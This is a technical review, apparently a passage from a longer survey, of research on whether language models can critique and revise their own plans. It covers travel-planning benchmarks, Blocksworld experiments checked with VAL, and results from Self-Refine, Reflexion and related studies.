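*RePrompt* (2024), which uses the record of such attempts to rewrite the planner's instructions, reports a related problem. Some constraints appeared in the feedback loop's reasoning, but the model did not address them consistently. The benchmark's checker ran only after the loop finished, so the loop could not use the correct verdicts.

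*NATURAL PLAN* (2024) reported a clearer negative result from a broader test. On trip-planning problems that required a route through several cities, self-correction significantly lowered the accuracy of every model tested. The paper suggests that stronger models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro may be overconfident when asked to correct their own solutions. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models revised their own answers, so the design is closer to a true self-feedback loop, but it doesn't separate errors of criticism from errors of revision.

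Models still had trouble making large repairs to their plans in 2026. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a travel agent that learned to correct local errors. In one failure, it chose a city and then found that no lodging there offered a private room that allowed parties. It had to choose another city and rebuild the trip to fix the plan, but it did not. Accurate criticism of the hotel isn't enough in such a case, because the decision that needs to change came much earlier in the plan.

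### How newer models score

Few recent scores on TravelPlanner itself cover models working alone. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 2025 on the 180 validation requests, after removing redundant reference material. Five of the model's plans (2.8%) passed when it answered directly, and one (0.6%) passed when it reasoned step by step first.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable score for a leading 2026 model. One likely reason is that researchers have moved on to harder benchmarks, because systems with added solvers now pass more than 97% of requests (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *GroupTravelBench*).

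TREK, a benchmark by Qi and colleagues, shows recent progress most clearly. It has 800 tasks over a synthetic database of 212,530 records. Of these tasks, 533 can be solved, and each has a human-checked solution. The other 267 are impossible, and the model should refuse them and give the right reason. Models look up the information themselves, as in TravelPlanner's harder setting. In 2026, GPT-5.6 produced a plan that passed every check on 46.2% of the solvable tasks. The median of the 15 models was 6.6%, and the weakest solved none.

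GPT-5.6's failures also differ from GPT-4-Turbo's. GPT-5.6 met travellers' unstated needs on only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but it passed every other type of check at least 86.7% of the time. The unstated needs are a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller, such as a family with children or a disabled person.

Of the 800 tasks, 680 involve at least one such type. If the solvable tasks have the same mix, about 54% of GPT-5.6's plans either met the unstated needs or had none to meet, and roughly 85% of those plans must also have passed everything else. The headline score therefore understates how well GPT-5.6 handles budgets, bookings and travel times together. It may also overstate how often the model fails to meet unstated needs, because a hotel can suit a family and still lack a facility on the list.

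Self-critique would be of limited use here, because the model would have to detect a need that it missed when it wrote the plan and that the request doesn't state explicitly.

More computation did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5.6 used the fewest tokens per request among the top-scoring models, while several models that used five to seven times as many scored below 10%. Only one pair of models allowed a comparison between longer reasoning and instruction following, and the model built for longer reasoning did worse. Qi and colleagues caution that the two were different versions, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled.

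Scores are much lower when the model has to find out what several people want. In GroupTravelBench, a model talks to simulated groups of travellers who don't volunteer their preferences, and then writes a single plan. Nine coded checks determine whether the plan is feasible. Qwen3.5-Plus did best, at 12%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 8% and GPT-5.1, without its reasoning mode, 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with TREK's, because the long conversation can itself cause failures and a plan can fail by leaving out a cost as well as by proposing an impossible journey.

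The *VeriTrip* benchmark (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) requires models to gather facts from 8,210 web documents that include outdated and contradictory information. GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and other models usually delivered a plan but often got facts or preferences wrong.

*TravelEval* (2026) found that models struggled to meet hard constraints, satisfy complex preferences and provide a good user experience at the same time. *DeepPlanning*, another 2026 benchmark, requires exact start and end times for each activity.

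*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models handled requests that changed during a conversation, so it is partly a test of revision. A traveller might lower the budget or report a closure, and the model had to change the plan while keeping the earlier requirements, but models often dropped some of them. The user supplied the criticism in these cases, so the errors show a weakness in revision that better self-criticism wouldn't fix.

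### Why benchmark makers prefer coded checks

Most of these benchmarks use programs to decide whether a plan is valid. Qi and colleagues argue that a score from a model judge can't guarantee that a traveller could carry out the plan, because a plan can score well and still contain an impossible step. They also want scoring to be reproducible. They cite research that found that model judges' scores depend on the order and length of answers, tend to be higher for the judge's own output, and vary from run to run. The bias toward a judge's own output is a particular concern for self-feedback, where a model always judges its own work.

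Xu and colleagues worry more about false acceptance. They argue that model judges often miss unsupported claims and small errors that arise when a plan combines several sources, so an itinerary with invented details can pass if it looks plausible. They instead use a program to compare each detail, such as a flight number or hotel name, with a database that the planner cannot see.

A coded check gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong for the traveller. In an example from VeriTrip, the budget check accepts any total up to one and a half times the stated limit, so a $2,900 trip would pass with a $2,000 budget. The program also accepts names that match only approximately.

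Benchmark makers use models to judge qualities that are hard to put into code. *Trip+* uses four models to rate how tiring or stressful a trip would be and takes the median, while a program checks its feasibility. In the benchmark from *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), one model judges using a scoring guide and a second reviews its judgements. Cheng and colleagues report that the strongest models score close to 80% on it, but that figure measures the quality of a conversation and can't be compared with TREK's 46.2%.

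Readers could easily confuse the two kinds of score in GroupTravelBench. Its model judge gave GPT-5.1 a score of 85.2 out of 100, while the coded checks found only 1% of GPT-5.1's plans valid. Cheng and colleagues had told the judge to assess the conversation and ignore anything the code already checked, so the gap between the scores doesn't show how well a model detects invalid itineraries.

### The missing test of recent critics

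Nobody seems to have repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison using a model from 2025 or 2026, or published false acceptance and false rejection rates for such a model on itineraries. The reasons benchmark makers give for avoiding model judges come largely from studies of other tasks. The closest recent evidence is a 2026 diagnostic study by Bo-Wen Zhang and colleagues. According to Cheng and colleagues, it attributes the remaining failures in travel planning partly to ineffective self-correction. This suggests that the problem persists, but doesn't show whether it lies in the critique or the revision.

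A useful repeat of the experiment would have the same model write, criticise and revise its plans, and compare each of its verdicts with the benchmark's. It would also need one condition in which the oracle gave only a pass or fail, and another in which the model just wrote several plans and chose one. TREK would suit this experiment because its plans can be scored without a model and every solvable task has a known solution.

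The result could differ from the 2024 one even if critics had not improved, because the plans they judge have improved. The hypothetical critic's approvals were correct only 17% of the time at GPT-4-Turbo's 4.4% pass rate, but they would be correct 79% of the time at GPT-5.6's 46.2% pass rate on TREK. This assumes that the critic's error rates stay the same, which may be optimistic, since Song and colleagues found that a stronger writer's errors were harder to detect.

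Revision would also be riskier. To raise accuracy, the share of wrong plans it fixes would have to exceed 86% of the share of correct plans it breaks, compared with about 5% at the older pass rate.

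## Experiments on formal planning and puzzles

Formal planning problems and puzzles have exact rules, so a program can determine whether an answer is right, and researchers can generate new problems of any size. On these problems, a group at Arizona State University found in 2023 and 2024 that GPT-4 was poor at critiquing its own plans. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models from 2024 became much more accurate through self-critique. Much of the difference comes from how researchers prompted the model to check a plan.

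### Blocksworld and how VAL checks a plan

Blocksworld has a table, some coloured blocks and a hand that can hold one block. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions:

- *Pick up* a block from the table. The block must be clear and the hand empty.
- *Put down* a block on the table. The hand must be holding it.
- *Unstack* a block from another. The first block must be on the second, it must be clear, and the hand must be empty.
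- *Stack* a block on another. The hand must be holding the first block, and the second must be clear.

Suppose the red block sits on the blue one, and the blue and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is a tower with yellow at the bottom, blue in the middle and red on top. This plan has six steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Situation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unstack red from blue | Red is on blue and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds red; blue is clear |
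| 2. Put down red | Hand holds red | All blocks are on the table; hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up blue | Blue is on the table and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds blue |
| 4. Stack blue on yellow | Hand holds blue; yellow is clear | Blue is on yellow; hand is empty |
| 5. Pick up red | Red is on the table and clear; hand is empty | Hand holds red |
| 6. Stack red on blue | Hand holds red; blue is clear | Red is on blue, which is on yellow |

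Every precondition holds and the final situation matches the goal, so the plan is valid. VAL checks plans the same way. Without step 2, it would reject the plan at "pick up blue" because the hand would still be holding red. If the plan stopped after step 4, every action would be possible but red would not be on blue, so VAL would report an unmet goal.

The plan itself lists only the actions, so a critic has to work out the middle and right-hand columns. A mistake about one situation can carry over into every later step.

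In Mystery Blocksworld, the version with disguised names, "clear" becomes "province", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and unstacking becomes "feast". Step 1 would read "feast object a from object b" and would require that a craves b, a has province, and there is harmony.

### GPT-4 as a critic in 2023

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 random Blocksworld problems. The planner's prompt contained the rules and one worked example. The critic received the rules, the problem and the proposed plan, and had to return a verdict and an explanation in any form.

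| Method | Problems solved | Plans written per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plan, no feedback | 40% | 1.00 |
| Self-critique | 55% | 3.48 |
| Feedback from VAL | 88% | 4.18 |

GPT-4 solved 15 more of the 100 problems with self-critique than with a single plan, but chance alone could produce a gap almost that large. Valmeekam and colleagues caution that part of the gain may come from having several attempts rather than from the criticism. The VAL result shows that the main problem was the critic, because GPT-4 could repair most of its plans when the feedback was accurate.

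Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid. The critic approved 54 of these, but also 38 of the 45 invalid plans. Only 54 of its 92 approvals (59%) were correct, so its approval would be a poor basis for sending a plan to a robot.

The experiment also varied the level of detail in VAL's feedback. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when the feedback showed only whether each plan was valid, 43 when it also included the first error, and 43 when it listed every error. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the level of detail matters little, though 50 problems are too few to rule out a useful difference.

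### Two more puzzles, and plain sampling

Stechly and colleagues extended the work to Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback.

They also tried plain sampling, asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 or 25 times without showing it earlier attempts. A sound verifier stopped the process at the first correct answer. A final condition had no verifier and returned the most common of 15 answers.

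| Method (GPT-4, 2024) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, right or wrong only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Plain sampling, 15 answers | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
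| Plain sampling, 25 answers | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that self-critique made GPT-4 worse on almost every task. The evidence is strong only in graph colouring, where accuracy fell from 16% to 2%. GPT-4 solved two fewer problems in the Game of 24 and four fewer in Mystery Blocksworld, which could be chance. In Blocksworld, accuracy rose from 40% to 55%, but these figures match those from 2023, so they probably aren't an independent confirmation.

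In one of the paper's graph-colouring examples, a baseless complaint from the critic made the colouring worse. The graph had 14 points and 17 connections. In one round, GPT-4's colouring had two errors, each a connection whose ends shared a colour. The critic missed both and wrongly reported that the ends of a third connection shared a colour. The reviser then recoloured both of those points, and the next colouring had five errors.

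Plain sampling did about as well as a sound verifier's feedback on three of the four tasks. GPT-4 seems to have succeeded on those three mostly because it guessed many times and a program could recognise a correct guess. Stechly and colleagues extend this conclusion to all four tasks, but their Blocksworld results don't fit it. An accurate explanation seems to have helped there, since GPT-4 reached 87% accuracy when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong and 72% with 25 plain samples.

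In the Game of 24, taking 150 plain samples and checking them with a verifier solved 70% of the problems. Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through partial solutions, was reported to solve 74% at about the same cost.

Plain sampling in this form needs a verifier to pick the answer, so someone who has only the model cannot use it. Without a verifier, choosing the most common answer was hardly better than asking once. That method is a fairer comparison for self-critique, which also has no verifier. In Blocksworld, self-critique scored 55% and choosing the most common answer scored 42%.

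### What a request for step-by-step checking changed

To test the critic separately, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge thousands of prepared answers, once by asking for a direct verdict and once by telling it to think step by step first.

| Task | False acceptance, direct | False acceptance, step by step | False rejection, direct | False rejection, step by step | Loop accuracy, direct | Loop accuracy, step by step |
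| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 0.2% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 3% | 32% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 10.7% | 95.8% | 60.2% | 2% | 0% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 7.6% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 55% | 53% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 3.2% | 97.1% | 72.8% | 0% | 5% |

When the critic judged answers directly, it failed in different ways on different tasks. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected nearly every answer, so the loop kept replacing correct ones.

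When the critic reasoned step by step in the Game of 24, it became almost perfect, and the loop's accuracy rose from 3% to 32%, within six points of the result with a sound verifier. This is a clear success for self-critique in a paper known for its negative results. However, the critic wrote 17 times as much text, and checking cost more than twice as much.

Checking an answer in the Game of 24 takes only three arithmetic operations. Checking a graph colouring means examining every connection separately, and checking a Blocksworld plan means tracking a situation that changes with each step. A general instruction to think step by step didn't make GPT-4 reliable at checking graph colourings or Blocksworld plans. With the instruction, it missed fewer invalid Blocksworld plans but rejected more valid ones, and the loop's accuracy hardly changed.

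### Why the critic's error rate was 84% in one paper and 19% in the other

GPT-4's false acceptance rate in Blocksworld was 84% in the 2023 paper and 19% in the 2024 one, but the two rates are for different sets of plans.

Valmeekam and colleagues calculated their false acceptance rate from the last plan in each loop. The loop ends when the critic approves a plan, so the final plans include every false acceptance. A correct rejection usually leads to another round, and the rejected plan isn't counted. GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans for the 100 problems. If the 248 discarded plans were all invalid, the critic judged 293 invalid plans and passed 38 of them, or 13%. The rate would be slightly higher if some of the discarded plans were valid.

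An error rate of 13% per plan is enough to explain the 84%. On a problem that GPT-4 never solves, the critic judges up to 15 invalid plans. If each one has an independent 13% chance of passing, the critic will pass at least one of them 88% of the time. A loop with many rounds therefore needs a much more accurate critic than a loop with a single check does.

Stechly and colleagues used a prepared set of 500 plans, with five kinds of plan for each of 100 problems. GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on the kind:

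| Kind of plan | Verdicts that were right | Critiques that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Contains an impossible action | 70 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Possible, but misses the goal | 98 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Random actions | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own, valid | 53 of 55 | 53 of 55 |
| GPT-4's own, invalid | 28 of 45 | 2 of 45 |

The random plans and those that missed the goal were easy to reject, which lowers the overall false acceptance rate. The rate for GPT-4's own invalid plans, the kind that matters in a self-feedback loop, was 38% (17 of 45). The rows add up to 49 false acceptances among 345 invalid plans (14%), but the paper reports 64 (19%) overall. It doesn't explain the discrepancy.

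Of GPT-4's own plans in this set, 55 were valid and 45 invalid, the same counts as for the final plans of the 2023 loop. They may be the same plans. If so, GPT-4 approved 38 of the invalid plans in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The 2024 prompt asked for the failed action and its unmet preconditions in a fixed format, which may have helped. But some improvement was likely anyway, because the 2023 loop had selected plans that the critic happened to approve.

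The critic's explanations, shown in the right-hand column, were less accurate than its verdicts. Forty of GPT-4's own plans contained an impossible action. The critic rejected 25 of them but never correctly identified both the impossible action and its unmet precondition. A reviser that followed those critiques would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

### Google DeepMind's step-by-step critic

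Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used a similar loop with model versions from October 2024. They wrote the problems in PDDL, a formal notation that lists every action's preconditions and effects, and gave the planner 16 worked examples. They also gave the critic a fixed procedure to follow for each action:

1. Copy out the action's preconditions from the rules.
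2. Check whether each precondition holds.
3. Apply the action and write down the resulting state.

This makes the model write out the table a reader would need to check the six-step plan above. The model can then look up each fact in that table, without having to judge the whole plan at once.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly rejected a 12-step plan at step 9, which called for the hand to pick up a block that had another block on top of it. The critique also wrongly claimed that the lower block was not on the table. So the procedure can produce a correct verdict even when part of the reasoning is wrong.

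The loop ran for up to ten rounds and VAL scored the last plan. Oracle feedback replaced the critic's verdict with VAL's.

| Problems (Gemini 1.5 Pro, October 2024) | First plan | Self-critique | Oracle feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% (with voting) | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% (with voting) | 37.3% |
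| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid problems involve moving a robot through rooms using keys. "With voting" means that the verdict on each plan came from a vote across five separate critiques. Without voting, accuracy on the smallest Blocksworld problems was 85.5%.

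On those problems, self-critique with voting achieved about 95% of the gain from oracle feedback. This evidence is much stronger than that in the earlier papers because the set has 600 problems and the margin of error is about three points.

The benefit of self-critique shrinks as problems get harder. It added 32.5 points on the easier Logistics set and 13.9 on the hard one, which has up to eight packages. On the hard Mini-Grid set it added 3.8 points, which is within the margin of error and less than a third of the oracle's gain. Even oracle feedback left most of the hard Logistics problems unsolved, so the planner is the main limit there. In Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique matched the oracle, but the planner still failed on more than 60% of problems with either kind of feedback.

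On the problems with three to five blocks, GPT-4o also improved, from 42.8% to 64.2%, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve in Blocksworld, which led Bohnet and colleagues to suggest that self-critique needs a capable model.

They also tested nine other planning domains with 21 problems each. Some gains were very large. Accuracy rose from 4.7% to 91.4% in a domain about satellites and from 3.8% to 100% in one called Movie, though an earlier method had already solved every Movie problem by reasoning step by step. The first Movie plans may have had a simple fault that a second look would fix, so these results are weaker evidence that a model can find subtle errors.

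### Which parts of the prompt mattered

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. About 56% of first plans were valid in every version.

| Critic's prompt | Accuracy after ten rounds | Model calls per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight worked critiques, five votes | 84.6% | 14.0 |
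| Eight worked critiques, two votes | 84.5% | 12.2 |
| Eight worked critiques, no voting | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No worked critiques | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Also without the domain's rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last prompt still asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning step by step, but it produced a gain of only about one point. It omitted one sentence, the rules and the three-step procedure, so the 22-point drop from 79.5% is the combined effect of all three omissions.

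Adding worked critiques as examples made almost no difference. This is reassuring because the researchers had used VAL to ensure the example verdicts were correct, a small amount of outside help that the version without examples avoids.

The number of calls fell along with accuracy. Each round takes one call for the plan and one for the critique, so the model wrote about three plans per problem with the best non-voting prompt and fewer than two with the weakest. The weaker critics approved plans sooner, and many of those plans were invalid. False acceptance was the most common error even with the better prompts, while false rejections were very rare.

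Two votes worked as well as five. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two votes either critique could veto a plan. This is a sensible rule because the critic's usual mistake is to approve an invalid plan. The result suggests that the model's errors varied enough between critiques for the second to catch some that the first missed.

### Why the papers disagree

Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with Stechly and colleagues' critic prompts and a single worked example for the planner. This experiment is the most useful evidence about the disagreement because it holds the model fixed.

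| Language of the problems | Critic's prompt | First plan | Self-critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Direct verdict | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Step by step | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Direct verdict | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Step by step | 39.2% | 65.0% |

The Gemini model gained less than one point when the problems were in English and it gave a verdict without checking the plan step by step, though the same model later gained nearly 40 points. If Bohnet and colleagues had tried only this version, they would probably have agreed with the earlier papers. Using PDDL and checking step by step each helped, and combining them helped most.

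The results also seem to depend on the model. GPT-4 did not benefit from step-by-step checking in Blocksworld, but Gemini gained about nine points from self-critique with a step-by-step prompt in English. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4's first plans were valid twice as often as Gemini's, and nobody has published GPT-4's results with the full three-step procedure.

Access to the rules can't explain the disagreement. Removing them hurt Gemini, but Stechly and colleagues had also put all of Blocksworld's rules in the critic's prompt. Plan length can't explain it either, since the main comparison used problems with three to five blocks in both cases. Skill at revision explains little, because GPT-4 reached 87% with VAL's feedback, close to Gemini's 91.5%.

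The remaining difference is how the critic worked. A model from 2024 could check short plans well if it wrote out the state after every action, but general requests to verify a plan didn't reliably make it write out those states. So the 2023 and 2024 results are better evidence about open-ended criticism by GPT-4 than about self-critique in general.

### The missing comparison with plain sampling

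Bohnet and colleagues did not compare their loop with the same number of plans sampled without criticism, so their results do not show whether the criticism improved later plans or only helped the model recognise a good plan when it wrote one.

Extra attempts alone can't easily explain the gain. The loop returns its last plan, so if the critic's verdicts were random and later plans were no better than earlier ones, accuracy would stay at about 56%. The weakest critic prompt scored close to that, at 57.5%. The better prompts must have made the verdicts more informative, the later plans better, or both.

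Good verdicts alone might have been enough for the loop to reach its 79.5% success rate. Three independent plans, each with a 56% chance of being valid, would include at least one valid plan 91% of the time. But real attempts at the same problem are far from independent. GPT-4's plans had a 40% chance of being valid, so 15 independent plans would almost always include a valid one, yet GPT-4's 15 attempts did so for only 68% of problems.

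A fair test would have the same critic judge fresh plans, with the same number of model calls but no criticism passed to the planner. The planner would also need some randomness, because Bohnet and colleagues mostly used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt. Their loop produced different plans because the prompt included earlier plans and critiques.

### Reasoning models

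Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they may check and revise a plan as they do so. Nobody seems to have repeated the Blocksworld loop with a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026, but several studies have tested separately how well such models plan or how well they judge plans.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a critic. It had two models judge prepared plans from PlanBench, which also supplied many of the Blocksworld problems above. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, even at its low reasoning setting. The paper's figures imply that GPT-4o rejected 32% of valid plans and accepted about 3% of invalid ones, while both of GPT-5's error rates were below 0.5%.

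If GPT-5 judged its own plans as well as it judged the prepared ones, it would have about a 7% chance of wrongly approving at least one of 15 invalid plans, compared with 88% for the GPT-4 critic of 2023. But it might find its own mistakes harder to spot, as GPT-4 did. The test also didn't ask for explanations, which were GPT-4's weakest point.

Ramani and colleagues were mainly testing a different method, in which the model translates the plan into formal logic for a program to check. With GPT-5, this method was less accurate than a direct verdict. Its accuracy was 95.9%, and another 6.9% of the translations gave no usable result.

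Newer models leave a critic little to correct on the original problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a December 2025 paper, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems without help across four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, and GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. A feedback loop tested on these sets today could improve the stronger model's score only slightly, however good its criticism.

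### Longer plans

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems but only 23.6% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that o1-preview's amount of reasoning did not grow as expected with the number of steps required.

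The model also had trouble recognising that a problem had no solution. Of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. None of those plans could work, so a reliable check of the finished plans would have caught them.

The strongest models now produce valid plans far longer than these. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and used VAL to check every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245 of the problems in a single attempt without tools, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. GPT-5 solved 205, and one of its valid plans had 1,729 steps.

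Disguising the names now lowers the best model's score much less. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only from 245 to 231, while GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152. This weakens the view that language models only retrieve familiar plans, although Gemini recognised four of the eight domains from their structure.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on about a third of the original problems, so a critic could help, but it is unknown whether a critic could check plans of this length. A critic with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each step would make at least one mistake on about 87% of 200-step plans.

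Evidence from a different task suggests that models may be able to check longer plans than they can reliably write. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) has models plan routes through grids with obstacles and, in a separate task, predict the results of given actions. Kimi-K2.5 solved half the planning problems at a length of about 30 actions, the Claude models tested did so at 23 to 25, and GPT-5.4 at 9. The strongest models could accurately predict the results of action sequences too long for them to plan reliably. Predicting the state after each action is the main part of the three-step checking procedure, so these models might be able to find errors in plans that they couldn't have written correctly, though the benchmark didn't test this.

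*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) directly tested the effect of plan length. It trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to judge plans of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of 101 to 200. The models remained accurate on the longer plans in some domains, but in the standard version of a domain called Colors, their accuracy fell as either the plan length or the number of objects grew. The structure of a domain can therefore matter as much as the length of the plan.

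Some current models also still accept faulty plans. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a model writes a problem in PDDL and then gives feedback on the resulting plan. With Gemma 4 31B, 29.2% of the plans could not be carried out, compared with 8.5% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The paper attributes Gemma's result to its frequent failure to point out faults in the plans.

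## When a second pass helps or hurts on other tasks

Most of the early claims for self-feedback came from tasks such as dialogue, acronyms and short programs, which have little in common with itineraries. These tasks are still relevant to planning because researchers have tested self-feedback on them with more models and more kinds of criticism. The results vary widely by task, and the differences suggest which features a task needs for a second pass to be worthwhile.

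### Self-Refine and its seven tasks

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues ran their feedback loop, Self-Refine, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Worked examples in the prompt showed each model how to identify a specific fault and propose a concrete change. For instance, when a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the feedback was that the code was slow and could use the formula N(N+1)/2, and the model rewrote the program accordingly.

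| Task (GPT-4, 2023) | What the score counts | First answer | After the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue response | Judges' preferences | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Sentiment reversal | Judges' preferences | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Acronym generation | Judges' preferences | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Code readability | Well-named variables, according to GPT-4 | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Constrained generation | Coverage of 20 to 30 required concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
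| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic problems | Correct answers | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The often-quoted average gain of about 20 points mixes different kinds of score. For dialogue, judges chose between the first response and the revised one, so the two figures add up to 100%, and the 49-point gap shows how much more often they preferred the revision, not a rise in a success rate. Three tasks were scored automatically: constrained generation, code optimisation and arithmetic. On these, the average gain over the three models was about 9 points, or about 3.5 without constrained generation.

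Arithmetic hardly improved because the critic rarely found anything wrong. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems. When an outside source could flag the model's current answer as wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 70 cases from code optimisation and arithmetic, half of them failures. Bad feedback caused nearly all the failures. The critic misidentified where the error was in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%. But a third of the successes came from partly wrong feedback, so a reviser can sometimes recover from a flawed critique.

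One comparison supports self-feedback more strongly than most planning results do. ChatGPT wrote four answers without feedback, and human judges preferred the refined answer to all four. So extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement on tasks judged by human preference.

### Reflexion and its outside signals

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, studied agents, which are models that act over many steps and see the results. An evaluator decides whether each attempt succeeded, and after a failure the agent tries again with its last few written comments, or reflections, in the prompt. The evaluator differed from task to task:

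| Task | What decided that an attempt had failed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld: 134 household tasks in a text game (GPT-3) | A rule that caught repeated or excessive actions; a model's verdict in a second version | 130 tasks solved with the rule, about 22 points above the baseline |
| HotpotQA: 100 questions answered by searching Wikipedia (GPT-4) | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% to 51% |
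| HumanEval: short Python programs (GPT-4) | Up to six tests that the model wrote and a computer ran | 80.1% to 91.0% |

These all rely on outside feedback, so none is intrinsic self-correction. The household game responds to every action, HotpotQA's evaluator used the answer key, and a test run shows how a program behaves, which the model could only predict while writing it.

On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% when it ran tests and wrote reflections on the results. When it reflected without running tests, it solved 52%. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent could not tell when a program was already right, so it kept making harmful edits. Running tests without writing reflections left the score at 60%. The gain and the loss each amount to only four programs, so they are suggestive at best.

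With the same method, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The loop stopped as soon as a program passed the model's own tests, but 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The computer ran the tests correctly, but they covered only what the model had thought to test.

WebShop, a harder task still, asks an agent to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request, which is closer to booking a trip than the other tasks are. The agent showed no sign of improving after four trials on 100 requests, and its reflections were of little use.

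### Results without the answer key

Huang and colleagues reran tests on which earlier work had reported gains. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer without the key.

| Model (2023) | Test | First answer | With the key | Without the key |
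| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain on CommonSenseQA with the answer key doesn't require any skill at correction. Each question has five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong and then tries two of the other four at random will fix half of its errors on average. That alone would have raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

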